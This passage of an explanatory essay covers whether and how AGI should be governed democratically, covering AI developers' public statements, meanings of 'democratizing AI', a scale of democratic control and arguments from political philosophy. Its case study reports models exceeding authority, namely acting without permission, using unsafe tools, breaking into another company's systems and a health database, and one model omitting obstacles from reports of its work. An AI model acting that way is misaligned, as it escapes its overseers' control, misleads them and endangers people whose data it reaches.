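# Democratic governance and public understanding of advanced AI as aims of AI developers

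## What have AI developers said about democratic control of AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. A few companies are trying to build one or both, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. People in the field call these companies developers or labs. They use "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time, including unreleased ones.

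Some developers have said that the public should share in decisions about AGI, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both used the word "democratic". Strictly, democratic governance means that the people subject to a decision, or representatives answerable to them, can make, change or block it, but most of the companies' statements are looser than that.

These statements matter more because the developers themselves currently make many of the largest decisions, including what to train (training is the computing process that produces a new model), how fast to go and what to release, and their published aims are one of the few standards to which outsiders can hold them. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, according to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next flagship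 model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Each company made that choice itself and could have chosen otherwise. Governments treat the heads of these firms as important decision-makers. When the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met the G7 leaders in June 2026, they sat at the same table, according to the newsletter Obsolete.

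### OpenAI's first two statements

In its 2018 Charter, which is still on its website, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It promised to use any influence it gained over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that would harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power".

The idea behind OpenAI's Charter is trusteeship. OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which makes it like a trustee who decides on behalf of beneficiaries. It did not promise those beneficiaries a vote or even a hearing. It offered to give way only to a competitor. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help, on terms to be settled case by case. OpenAI also expected to publish less of its research as safety and security concerns grew, while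 sharing more work on safety, policy and standards.

Five years later, OpenAI went much further in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). It now described AGI as AI "generally smarter than humans", and it wanted not only the benefits of AGI and access to it but also its governance to be "widely and fairly shared". OpenAI hoped that the world's institutions would eventually agree on wide bounds for how people may use AI, within which individual users could choose. In the meantime, it would run experiments to gather outside opinion. It also called for independent audits before release, for governments to have insight into the largest training runs, for developers to share information about progress with the public, and for "public consultation for major decisions".

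Consultation is much weaker than shared governance, because a company that consults can still make the final decision alone. The main restraints OpenAI described as already in place were internal: a nonprofit that governed the company and could override its commercial interests, and a cap on shareholders' returns. Since October 2025, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* has carried a note at the top stating that its account of the company's structure is out of date.

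### "Our principles"

OpenAI made its fullest commitment to democratic decisions in April 2026, in *Our principles*, published under the name of its chief executive (Altman, 2026). Altman describes two possible futures, one in which a small handful of companies control superintelligence and another in which people hold power in a decentralized way. He thinks the second is much better, so OpenAI aims to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". Under democratization, the first of his five principles, he adds that OpenAI must not only broaden access but also ensure that "key decisions about AI are made via democratic processes" and on egalitarian lines.

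Altman says explicitly that this comes on top of giving everyone access. He says only that the labs should not be the sole deciders, which leaves them a share in the decisions. He does not say which decisions are key, which public should make them when people around the world use the product, or what process they should use. An act of Congress would presumably qualify, as might a treaty, a referendum or a citizens' assembly (a group of people chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations or decisions), but these would give power to quite different people. He sets no date and no test for judging whether OpenAI has failed. He is far more specific about supply, and defends the company's huge purchases of computing power and its data centers around the world as steps towards prosperity for everyone.

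He comes closest to proposing an outside check under resilience, the fourth principle. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". But working with these groups does not by itself give them a veto, and the wording seems to let OpenAI judge when such a period has begun.

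The last principle, adaptability, allows the company to revise its positions as it learns. For example, Altman says OpenAI might one day trade some of its users' freedom for more resilience. There is a fair case for this flexibility. He recalls that OpenAI once hesitated to publish GPT-2, an early language model, over fears that turned out to be misplaced, and sticking to those views would have served nobody well. As a safeguard, he offers openness about when, how and why the principles change. That may be enough for most of the principles, but it suits democratization poorly, because OpenAI could withdraw a promise to share decisions by announcing the change, without giving the people it made the promise to any say.

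The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* said it was unclear how democratic decisions would work while AI labs put millions into lobbying through Super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend without limit. It also pointed out that Altman's two futures leave out a market of many competing providers, so OpenAI could remain a central supplier and still describe the result as decentralized. It read the principle as a jab at Anthropic, whose limits on the use of its models had irritated the Pentagon. If that reading is right, Altman partly meant that a supplier should not overrule an elected government, which is different from giving citizens a say over OpenAI. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) compared the post with the Charter, found that the emphasis had moved from long-term safety to power, and suggested that growing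 political pressure and the prospect of regulation might explain the change.

OpenAI published two further texts in June. One, a public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026), reprinted the five principles without the sentence on democratic processes. The omission may not be significant, because OpenAI cut all five principles to their opening sentences, and the agenda also supports regulation by elected legislatures. OpenAI backs state measures on frontier safety in California, New York and Illinois, and a federal law that would require a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate the most capable models. It also wants the federal law, once it is comprehensive, to displace state laws on the same risks.

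Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, go a little further on institutions. They write that people, institutions and societies should shape the future, "not only" the companies, and they want an international organization to enable coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed. But the current goals they list for OpenAI are to build an automated AI researcher, accelerate the economy and give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". The list mentions collective decision-making only once, as something that automated research is supposed to help bring about.

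### Anthropic: informing the public, then governing democratically

In March 2026 Anthropic founded the Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark, to "tell the world what we're learning" about the challenges of powerful AI as the company builds it. Anthropic reasons that developers have information "that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess", and that society will soon face large questions about jobs, security and the values of AI systems. The Institute combines a team that tests the limits of what the models can do, a team that studies how people use AI, and a team of economists.

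Anthropic also calls the Institute "a two-way street". Its staff are to talk with workers and communities who expect AI to upend their lives, and what they hear will inform the Institute's research and how the company "chooses to act". This is public input, which Anthropic may use or ignore. In the same announcement, Anthropic asks, without answering, who should be told if AI systems begin to improve themselves and how the world should govern such systems.

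In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up, and added that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". He thought a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. In one of the three steps of his plan, titled "Democratic Coordination", frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. The title is apt to mislead because "democratic" describes the countries, while the parties to the agreement are companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and observed that Anthropic was by then winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow.

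Amodei was more specific in a CBS interview that month, quoted in Obsolete. Asked whether he would give up the technology to the government, he answered that a single government could abuse it just as easily as a single company. He could imagine a combination of democratically elected governments exercising "some kind of joint governance", but he was unsure about "handing over" the company and thought the arrangement would take years. Obsolete contrasts that timeline with Amodei's own view that powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. Its deeper objection is that nobody voted to build AGI, and that any legitimate democratic process would begin with whether to build it. The objection applies equally to OpenAI, which wrote in 2023 that stopping AGI's development forever was neither possible nor desirable, and so decided for itself a question that the public might want to decide first.

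### November 2026: human control and democratic control

In November the argument shifted from whether companies or the public should decide to whether people or machines should. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026), OpenAI's head of strategic futures, writing in a personal capacity, considered how people can keep control of their institutions as AI grows more capable. A week later, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She quoted Amodei as saying in February that he wanted to "turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases, and also quoted his remark that people should stay in charge in many cases.

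Amodei replied the same day that the charge was absurd, and wrote that a constant theme of his essays was "the need for AI to be governed by legitimate democratic processes". He argued that even if autocracy made better and faster decisions, as its advocates have claimed since antiquity, that would not justify giving up self-determination, and that the same applies to government by AI. He treated letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug, as a separate question on which his view was mixed. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that he concluded that no single party should decide how much autonomy AI gets, and that governments, society, companies and individuals should each settle part of it. The blogger thezvi quotes the post at length in *Being Against Handoverism* and finds it consistent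 with all of Amodei's other public statements, but still wonders what democratic control would mean in practice.

Amodei gave part of an answer within days, in a second essay on pacing. According to La Nación, he proposed laws under which government agencies or authorized third parties would test models and could block those that pose an unacceptable risk. The laws would also let regulators stop the training or deployment of models that exceed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. A regulator with that power, answerable to an elected government, could make decisions that developers must carry out even if they disagree. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei treats these proposals as a minimum and opposes broadly displacing state law.

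OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same week, concerns people in general. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI proposes that developers show sufficient safeguards before they pass successive thresholds, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) prints in full, Altman added that "soon society will have to decide" how far past human intelligence it is willing to let AI go. He called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

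Keeping AI under human control does not determine which people control it. If three chief executives directed every superintelligent system on Earth, AI would be under human control, but almost nobody would have a say. Altman also distinguishes the two problems. The Free Press Journal cites a September post in which he lists humans losing control to AI and power concentrating in one person or company as separate ways AI could go very badly. Limits on how smart AI may become address the first risk but do little about the second unless somebody outside the companies sets them.

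Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on November 22 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" and that the industry should build technology that gives all humans "greater agency and empowerment", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called on all labs to spend most of their computing power on serving people and customers rather than on AI that improves itself. That proposal addresses what AI should be used for, but it leaves the labs to decide how to use their computing power. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley quoted by Common Dreams, complained that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down "or even that the government should intervene".

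The heads of xAI and Google DeepMind have commented on related subjects. Mills reports that Elon Musk of xAI has repeated his long-held view that humans will become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives, while backing technology that would link brains to computers to keep people ahead. His forecast includes no proposal about who should govern. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Altman and Musk in backing calls for greater caution. Caution concerns the pace of development, and a company can be cautious without consulting anyone. These remarks do not show whether either company has a policy on democratic control, and it is equally unclear whether Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have one.

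### Decisions, understanding and access

The companies' texts conflate broad access to AI, public understanding of it, and democratic control over it, but one can be achieved without another. A developer can give a billion people a free chatbot without letting any of them influence the next model. It can also publish everything it learns, so that the public understands the technology, and still give the public no say in what it does next. A legislature can hold real power over frontier AI while knowing little about what the labs have built.

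OpenAI conflates these aims most often. In 2023 it predicted that "democratized access" would lead to decentralized power, drawing a political conclusion from a claim about customers. Its June agenda says that democracies should ensure people have "real agency to shape the AI future they want", but OpenAI's response is to commit to making its technology freely and safely accessible. Anthropic's Institute is meant to improve understanding of AI, while the regulators Amodei proposes are meant to influence decisions about it.

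In 2023, OpenAI made a serious argument that public access to AI would produce understanding, which would make good decisions possible. If a developer releases a series of systems, each somewhat stronger than the last (a practice called iterative deployment), people experience the benefits and harms for themselves, institutions have time to adapt, and the public can work out collectively what it wants while the stakes are still fairly low. Whether using a chatbot teaches people much about where AI is heading is an empirical question. The argument also depends on developers releasing their systems, since the public cannot learn by using a system that stays inside the company. Castro cites reports from November that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether some of their companies' internal models could safely be released at all.

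## What can "democratizing AI" mean?

Companies talked about democratizing AI long before OpenAI made democratization one of its principles. Microsoft promised in 2016 to take AI "from the ivory towers and make it accessible to all". Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, adopted the motto "AI by the people, for the people". *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found that people often meant different things by the word, and distinguished four meanings: democratizing AI's use, development, profits or governance.

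### Use, development, profits and governance

Democratizing the use of AI means making it easier for more people to get and operate. The main goal is to spread the benefits, such as medical advice for someone who lives far from a doctor, or a well-drafted complaint from someone who struggles with formal writing. Developers also learn from wide use, because customers find faults and misuses that internal testers did not imagine. The methods are mostly commercial and include lower prices, simpler interfaces and help with setup, though some regions also need better internet access. A developer worried about misuse can release a model in stages, starting with smaller versions.

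Democratizing development means letting more people help to build AI. Its advocates hope for faster progress, products that suit people who differ from the staff of a few rich labs, and more outside scrutiny of each model's flaws. Developers can share their models, lend computing power, teach skills or supply tools that require no programming. For example, the company Hugging Face, with French government funding, coordinated more than a thousand volunteers who built BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Restricting access to a shared model is hard, though. Meta gave the trained parameters of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and somebody leaked them a week later.

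Democratizing profits means sharing the money made from AI more widely. The goals are to keep the gap between leading and lagging countries from widening, to support people who lose their jobs, and to compensate those whose writing and art trained the models. Governments could share the money through taxes and a universal basic income, and companies could do so through philanthropy. Seger and colleagues also describe a middle way, the Windfall Clause, in which a company would voluntarily make a binding commitment to donate a meaningful part of its profits in any year when they exceeded a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output.

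Democratizing governance means giving more of the people affected by AI influence over how others use, develop and share it. The aims are to stop one company from making a reckless decision for everyone, to share benefits and burdens fairly, and to settle questions of value on which people reasonably differ. Legislatures and regulators are the obvious means, but their authority stops at national borders. Bodies that bring together companies, academics and campaigners can work across borders. Open consultations can too, but their participants are self-selected, so they have a weak claim to speak for anyone else. Seger and colleagues see more promise in citizens' assemblies whose members represent the affected population. They seek legitimacy, which they define as acceptance that the process was fair and well considered, and do not expect everyone to like the result.

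Even specialists define these categories differently. *Shared Code*, the Collective Intelligence Project's guide to reforming AI companies, uses "democratizing development" to mean using public input and co-design so that AI reflects different communities' values, which is close to what others would call governance. The guide also recommends stakeholder councils whose decisions "may or may not be binding", so a council could have control or only be consulted.

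### Why governance comes first

These aims often support one another, but they can also conflict. If the public wants to restrict access to a certain kind of AI system, a developer that complies makes governance more democratic but makes use, and probably development, less so. AI for drug discovery is a plausible example. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from running such a tool, and somebody could use it to design toxins. A licensed laboratory could run it instead and share the benefits by making the resulting medicines available to everyone.

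Democratizing AI development can also undermine democratic governance. Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, defended publishing Stable Diffusion by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling the most powerful technology in the world. But Stability AI was also unelected when it decided to publish the model. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a company that publishes one prevents the public from making that decision later.

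Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence. They argue that the other three aims all concern access, to AI or to the money it makes, and that access can do harm as well as good. Whether wider access is desirable in a particular case depends on the interests and values of the people it affects, which they can express through democratic processes. Sometimes the public will choose restriction, as societies have with certain medicines, nuclear weapons and hazardous laboratories, and then restriction is the democratic outcome. A company that calls its product launch "democratization" is therefore assuming that the public would have chosen the launch. Seger and colleagues suggest that people who only mean "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility".

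This argument is convincing about the meaning of "democratizing" but less so about the value of access. A patient who uses a chatbot to understand a diagnosis benefits from it whatever the majority thinks, and people who see such uses as an individual right will say that a vote should not be able to take them away.

The blogger Michael Dickens shares this concern about majorities. In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (2026), he uses "democratizing AI" to mean ensuring that many people have access to artificial superintelligence (ASI). He contrasts this with a single dominant AI that is controlled by a democratic government or directed by popular vote. Either arrangement could let the majority force its wishes on everyone else, so he writes of preserving civil liberties rather than democracy. He thinks people will keep their liberties after superintelligence arrives only if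 whoever controls it allows them to. Spreading AI among many people and putting an elected government in charge of it are therefore rival safeguards, although politicians and companies call both democratic.

But Dickens also relies on collective decisions. He would like a vote on whether companies may build unsafe superintelligence that improves itself. His plan for spreading AI is to give everyone each new generation in turn, with every improvement small enough that its owner could not defeat the rest of the world. He gives this plan perhaps a 1–10% chance of working, and concedes that keeping the steps small would require a binding international agreement, with monitoring and a means of shutting down violators. So governance comes first here too, for the practical reason that broad access may not last unless somebody can decide how fast AI improves and enforce that decision.

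### Five decisions and four questions

"Governance" covers at least five decisions about AGI: whether to build it, how fast to go, what values and limits to give it, who may use it, and who gets the gains. For each decision, it helps to ask who sets the agenda, who decides, whether the decision binds the developer, and which people count as the public. The agenda is easy to overlook, but a company that controls it can hold a fair vote on its chatbot's tone without ever consulting anyone about the pace of training.

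Developers set the agenda on whether to build AGI by starting to build it. A national legislature could still forbid it, or several governments could ban it by treaty. A ban in one country would bind only the companies within its reach, but AGI would affect people everywhere. Letting the citizens of a lab's home country make this decision would therefore be convenient, but it would leave out most of the people affected.

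AI companies mostly decide for themselves how fast to develop AI. In August 2026 OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that type on hold, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It ended its September pause after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI itself decided both that there was a problem and that it had done enough about it. The regulators that Amodei proposed in November would change this.

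Values and limits range from a chatbot's manners to the risks it may take with other people's safety. Users can reasonably choose the manners, and different cultures may want different defaults. Limits on persuasion are harder to settle, because an AI may persuade someone other than the person paying for it. If only users decided, they would set the limits on how they could use AI to influence other people.

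Decisions about who may use a system raise the same difficulty. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it first gave access to a limited set of organizations and reserved the strongest cybersecurity features for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In November it began selling to the public models with cyber capabilities comparable to those it had restricted to vetted security teams two weeks earlier, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*. Banks now have to assume that attackers have the same tools as their defenders. Bank customers bear some of that risk even if they have never used an OpenAI product.

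Elected governments already have more power over how the gains from AI are distributed than over other decisions about AI, because they can tax. But legislatures spend tax revenue mainly on their own citizens, and people abroad who lose their jobs to AI can't vote for them. Money from the Windfall Clause could reach those people. The clause would bind any company that signed it, but it would not be very democratic, because the company would decide whether to sign and an appointed distributor would choose which projects to fund.

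### The Democracy Levels

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a way to measure how much of a decision a company or government has handed over to a democratic process. They borrowed the idea from the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars, where control passes by degrees from driver to machine. Here, power passes from a "unilateral authority", which can decide without anyone's approval, to a process whose participants are equal in some essential respect. Their running example is a set of rules on how AI systems may persuade people.

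| Level | What the democratic process does | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes them alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision, when the company asks and on a question the company chooses | Participants make recommendations, which the company interprets as it writes the rules |
| L2 | Specifies the decision in full | Participants write the rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a method it fixed beforehand |
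| L3 | Makes a binding decision | Participants write the rules and the company cannot veto them, provided they are feasible and within the remit |
| L4 | Starts automatically and binds | The company commits in advance to a condition, such as the deployment of a new model, that triggers a binding process |
| L5 | Governs the whole system | Democratic bodies that check one another also decide when to reopen the rules, and how |

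A decision moves up a level each time the democratic process takes over another role from the company. L1 is easy to reach because a company that invites recommendations can interpret them as it likes. L2 requires participants to produce something the company can implement directly, such as a finished policy, and requires the company to say in advance on what grounds or by what procedure it could reject the result. At L3 the company gives up its veto, and may need legal or technical means to bind itself. At L4 it also gives up control over timing, so it can no longer avoid awkward questions by not raising them. At L5, the highest level, it also loses control of the procedure.

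A company can be at different levels for different kinds of decisions. Ovadya and colleagues imagine one that is at L2 for decisions to release new models and at L4 for its rules for model behavior. A company could also limit its commitment, for instance by making a process binding for two years.

A higher level is not always better, because the levels measure only how much power a company has given up. If the participants are badly informed or unrepresentative, or if outsiders can manipulate them, a company at L3 has bound itself to a bad decision. Ovadya and colleagues therefore separately assess the quality of the process, the company's ability to carry out the results, and the public's trust in them. For example, the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta regularly enough to count as L4, but Meta did not design the board to represent the public.

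The levels also don't settle which public counts. Whoever designs a process has to specify its "constituent population", and how representative the participants are depends on how well they reflect that population. A developer could reach L3 with a panel that perfectly mirrored its paying subscribers and excluded everyone else. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for sharing a decision is stronger when its burdens or benefits fall on third parties, when those people cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of a democratic process. All three criteria favor including the people affected, whether or not they are customers.

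### One decision: GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when this was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

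OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though it was better than earlier models at finishing demanding work without human help, according to reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's report. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing it from getting lazy when it meets an obstacle. Tests can measure both tendencies, but they cannot determine how much of one to give up for the other.

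The decision was probably prudent. OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems that summer, and a model that exceeds its authority and then misreports what it did is hard to supervise. In terms of the four senses, though, OpenAI restricted use and did not change governance, and releasing the model would not have changed governance either.

OpenAI set the agenda by choosing the standard and when to apply it, and it also made the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for handling severe risks from its models, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. This decision may not have followed that exact process, but everyone involved in the process belongs to the company. The committee is more independent than the rest. OpenAI put Zico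 Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, in charge of it and promised to brief it on safety tests before major releases, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. The committee may well restrain the executives, but the public cannot appoint or remove its members. OpenAI could also have reversed the decision the next day. It had already begun rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, as the Free Press Journal reported.

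Elected lawmakers had some indirect influence. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of several laws, including a California act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and uses it to document how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. But a duty to document procedures leaves much to the company's judgment, and OpenAI itself set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

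The affected public includes more than OpenAI's customers. Customers lost a more capable assistant, but the people most at risk from a model that exceeds its authority may be those whose data it accesses. Rai mentions that another experimental OpenAI model had accessed an Australian health system database. The patients in such a database may not use OpenAI's products, and most of them could not vote for the American legislators who might regulate the company.

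The decision therefore sits at L0. At L1, OpenAI might have asked a representative panel how to weigh persistence against restraint, then made its own decision. At L2, the panel would have written a release standard that applied unless OpenAI vetoed it through a procedure announced in advance. At L3, OpenAI would have had no veto. At L4, a binding review might have started automatically whenever a new model did worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty or obedience. At L5, democratic bodies could have changed that trigger or how the panel was chosen.

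Any panel would have needed more than the few days or weeks before a launch to learn the subject and deliberate properly. But it could have set the standard months earlier and left engineers or outside testers to measure whether the model met it. Ovadya and colleagues include safety thresholds for releasing more capable models among the decisions that may deserve a democratic process.

A panel might also have made a worse decision. If it had valued hard work in an assistant more than caution, GPT-6.1 Astra might have met its standard, and the decision would have been more democratic but also more dangerous. OpenAI may have made the right decision, but the people affected had no power to require or overturn it.

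They were in the same position on November 17, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card, OpenAI's report on the model's tests and risks. According to the card, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it acts as people intend, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how that model reported on its work. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been better than GPT-6.1 Astra in this respect, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to accept the remaining fault, but again OpenAI alone decided how much was acceptable.

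## Should AGI be governed democratically?

People defend democratic control of AGI on two grounds. Some expect the public to make better decisions than developers would, or at least to avoid the worst ones. Others think it wrong for a few people to make such decisions for everyone, however well the decisions turn out. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) calls these instrumental and non-instrumental reasons, and notes that advocates don't always make clear which they mean. The distinction matters because proof that experts choose better would defeat an instrumental argument but not a non-instrumental one.

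### A say for everyone affected

One non-instrumental argument has two premises:

1. If a decision significantly affects someone's basic interests, that person has a claim to a say in it.
2. Decisions about whether and how to build AGI will significantly affect almost everyone's basic interests.

It follows that almost everyone has a claim to a say in those decisions.

Political theorists call the first premise the all-affected principle. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) traces its appeal to the intuition that having a say lets people shape their lives together instead of being at the mercy of forces they barely control. The second premise comes largely from AI developers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that AI may cause lasting job losses, is likely to become the main source of military and economic power for any nation, and may eventually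 threaten humanity. A company that makes such forecasts can't easily reject this premise, though a skeptic who expects AGI to be an ordinary product can.

If affected people should have a say, it is odd that people vote only with others in their own country. The political philosopher Robert Goodin explains the custom in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024). People who lived near one another used to interact more often and with more certainty than people who lived far apart, on more subjects and with deeper effects, so they had good reason to make rules together. But distance was always a rough guide to who affects whom, and it is now a poor one. Goodin argues that if people on the other side of the world now affect us as our neighbors do, we have the same reasons to vote with them. AGI would be an extreme case, since a model trained in Texas could put a translator in Nairobi out of work within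 weeks of its release.

The usual objection to giving a vote to everyone a decision affects is that it makes the electorate unbounded. Almost any large decision affects somebody abroad, so the principle seems to give everyone a vote on everything. It is also hard to know whom a decision will affect before it is made, so the only safe electorate includes everyone whom any of the options might affect.

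Goodin accepts much of this. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011) holds that in an ideal world there would be no limits on who may vote, but still limits on what people may vote about. He suggests that local governments could keep local matters, while a higher tier with limited powers would handle only what crosses borders, with a vote for everyone affected. Some private matters would remain outside the authority of any government. Under this scheme, a Brazilian might have a vote on whether American companies may let AI systems improve themselves, but not on whether schools in Ohio use AI tutors.

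In principle this answers the objection, but a world body for AGI would face a further problem because it would have a single purpose. Goodin defends "one person, one vote" because people's stakes even out when a government handles many different issues, but he concedes that they may not in a single-purpose body such as a school board. Giving more votes to people with more at stake would tempt everyone to exaggerate their stakes. Stakes differ least for catastrophic risks, where each person has one life to lose, and most for jobs, where a translator may have far more at stake than a farmer.

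No world body gives everyone affected by AGI a vote, and Goodin observes that people who already have a vote rarely want to share it. For now, national legislatures would have to do most of the governing, and they would exclude most of the people affected. That is a serious defect under the all-affected principle, but a company's board excludes even more of them. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) state the principle as requiring that people affected by a decision be able to influence it. That may require less than a vote, so governments could partly satisfy the principle by consulting people abroad.

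### Power needs authorization

Another non-instrumental argument concerns power:

1. Anyone who governs other people needs their authorization and must answer to them.
2. A developer that builds and runs AGI would govern other people.

So such a developer would need the public's authorization and would have to answer to it.

The philosopher Seth Lazar defends the first premise in *Lecture I* (2024), on governing the "algorithmic city". He thinks people can ask of any power what it is for, how its holder uses it, and who holds it. A good answer to one question doesn't settle the others. If a stranger took over a town's finances, balanced the budget and followed every accounting rule, the residents could still object that nobody had put him in charge. Lazar argues that the authority to govern has to come from the community, through democratic procedures.

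His lecture concerns the companies whose algorithms mediate between people. *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (Lazar and Pascal, 2024), which Harvard's Ash Center also published as *AGI and Democracy*, applies similar reasoning to AGI. Lazar and Pascal argue that building AGI is a choice being made by a few people at a few companies, and that no board of directors can represent everyone whose life AGI would change. Asking the public for suggestions doesn't solve this, because the company still decides which suggestions to invite. Lazar and Pascal expect that once investors have put in tens of billions of dollars, financial interests will determine the company's priorities, whatever its legal structure.

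The second premise is more doubtful, because it is possible to change people's lives without governing them, as Henry Ford did when he changed how Americans lived. An AI developer comes closer to governing than Ford did, because it keeps setting rules after the sale. It decides what its model will refuse to do and can change that overnight for every customer. If employers, banks and public agencies come to rely on the model, those rules will also affect people who never chose to use it.

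Even if developers do govern, ordinary law may be enough to authorize them. Elected legislatures wrote the laws on companies, product safety and liability, and can tighten those laws. On this view, a developer that obeys the law is acting within limits set by voters' representatives and needs no further democratic authorization.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, reply that laws leave many important choices open. Legislators could require AI-generated text to carry a watermark without deciding whether companies may replace their translators with AI. Wielinga and Buijsman draw on the political theorist Iris Marion Young's idea of domination, in which some people determine the conditions under which others act, and those others have no comparable power in return. That imbalance remains when a law doesn't address a question.

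Taken alone, this reply would imply that companies need a public mandate for most of their decisions, since the law doesn't address those either. Few people think a supermarket needs one to install self-checkout machines. Legislators' silence counts as permission in such cases because they know roughly what companies are doing and have time to step in. Neither condition clearly holds for AGI. Legislators can hardly have permitted an unreleased model they have never heard of, and they may not be able to undo what it does. The "ordinary law" objection is therefore stronger if developers tell legislators what they are building.

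Wielinga and Buijsman also cite evidence that people value control for its own sake. In a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues, groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. People thought the algorithm was fairer when they could discuss and change its results, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Explaining how it worked did not have this effect. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that people may instead have thought it fairer because they tried alternatives and discovered that the algorithm had already found the best division.

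### Developers gain from risks that others bear

An instrumental argument starts from the developer's incentives. A company tends to pursue a project when it expects to gain more than it loses. A company that builds AGI would keep much of the gains but bear only a small share of the losses in a catastrophe. It will therefore sometimes take risks that leave society worse off, so the people who would bear the losses should be able to stop it.

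Suppose, for illustration, that the project has a 99% chance of success, which is worth $1 trillion to the company and $5 trillion to society, including the company. The remaining 1% is the chance of a catastrophe that costs $1,000 trillion, of which the company bears 0.1%.

| | The company | Society, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from success | $1 trillion | $5 trillion |
| Loss in a catastrophe | $1 trillion | $1,000 trillion |
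| Expected loss at a 1% risk | $0.01 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Expected gain minus expected loss | +$0.98 trillion | −$5.05 trillion |
| Highest risk worth taking | 50% | About 0.5% |

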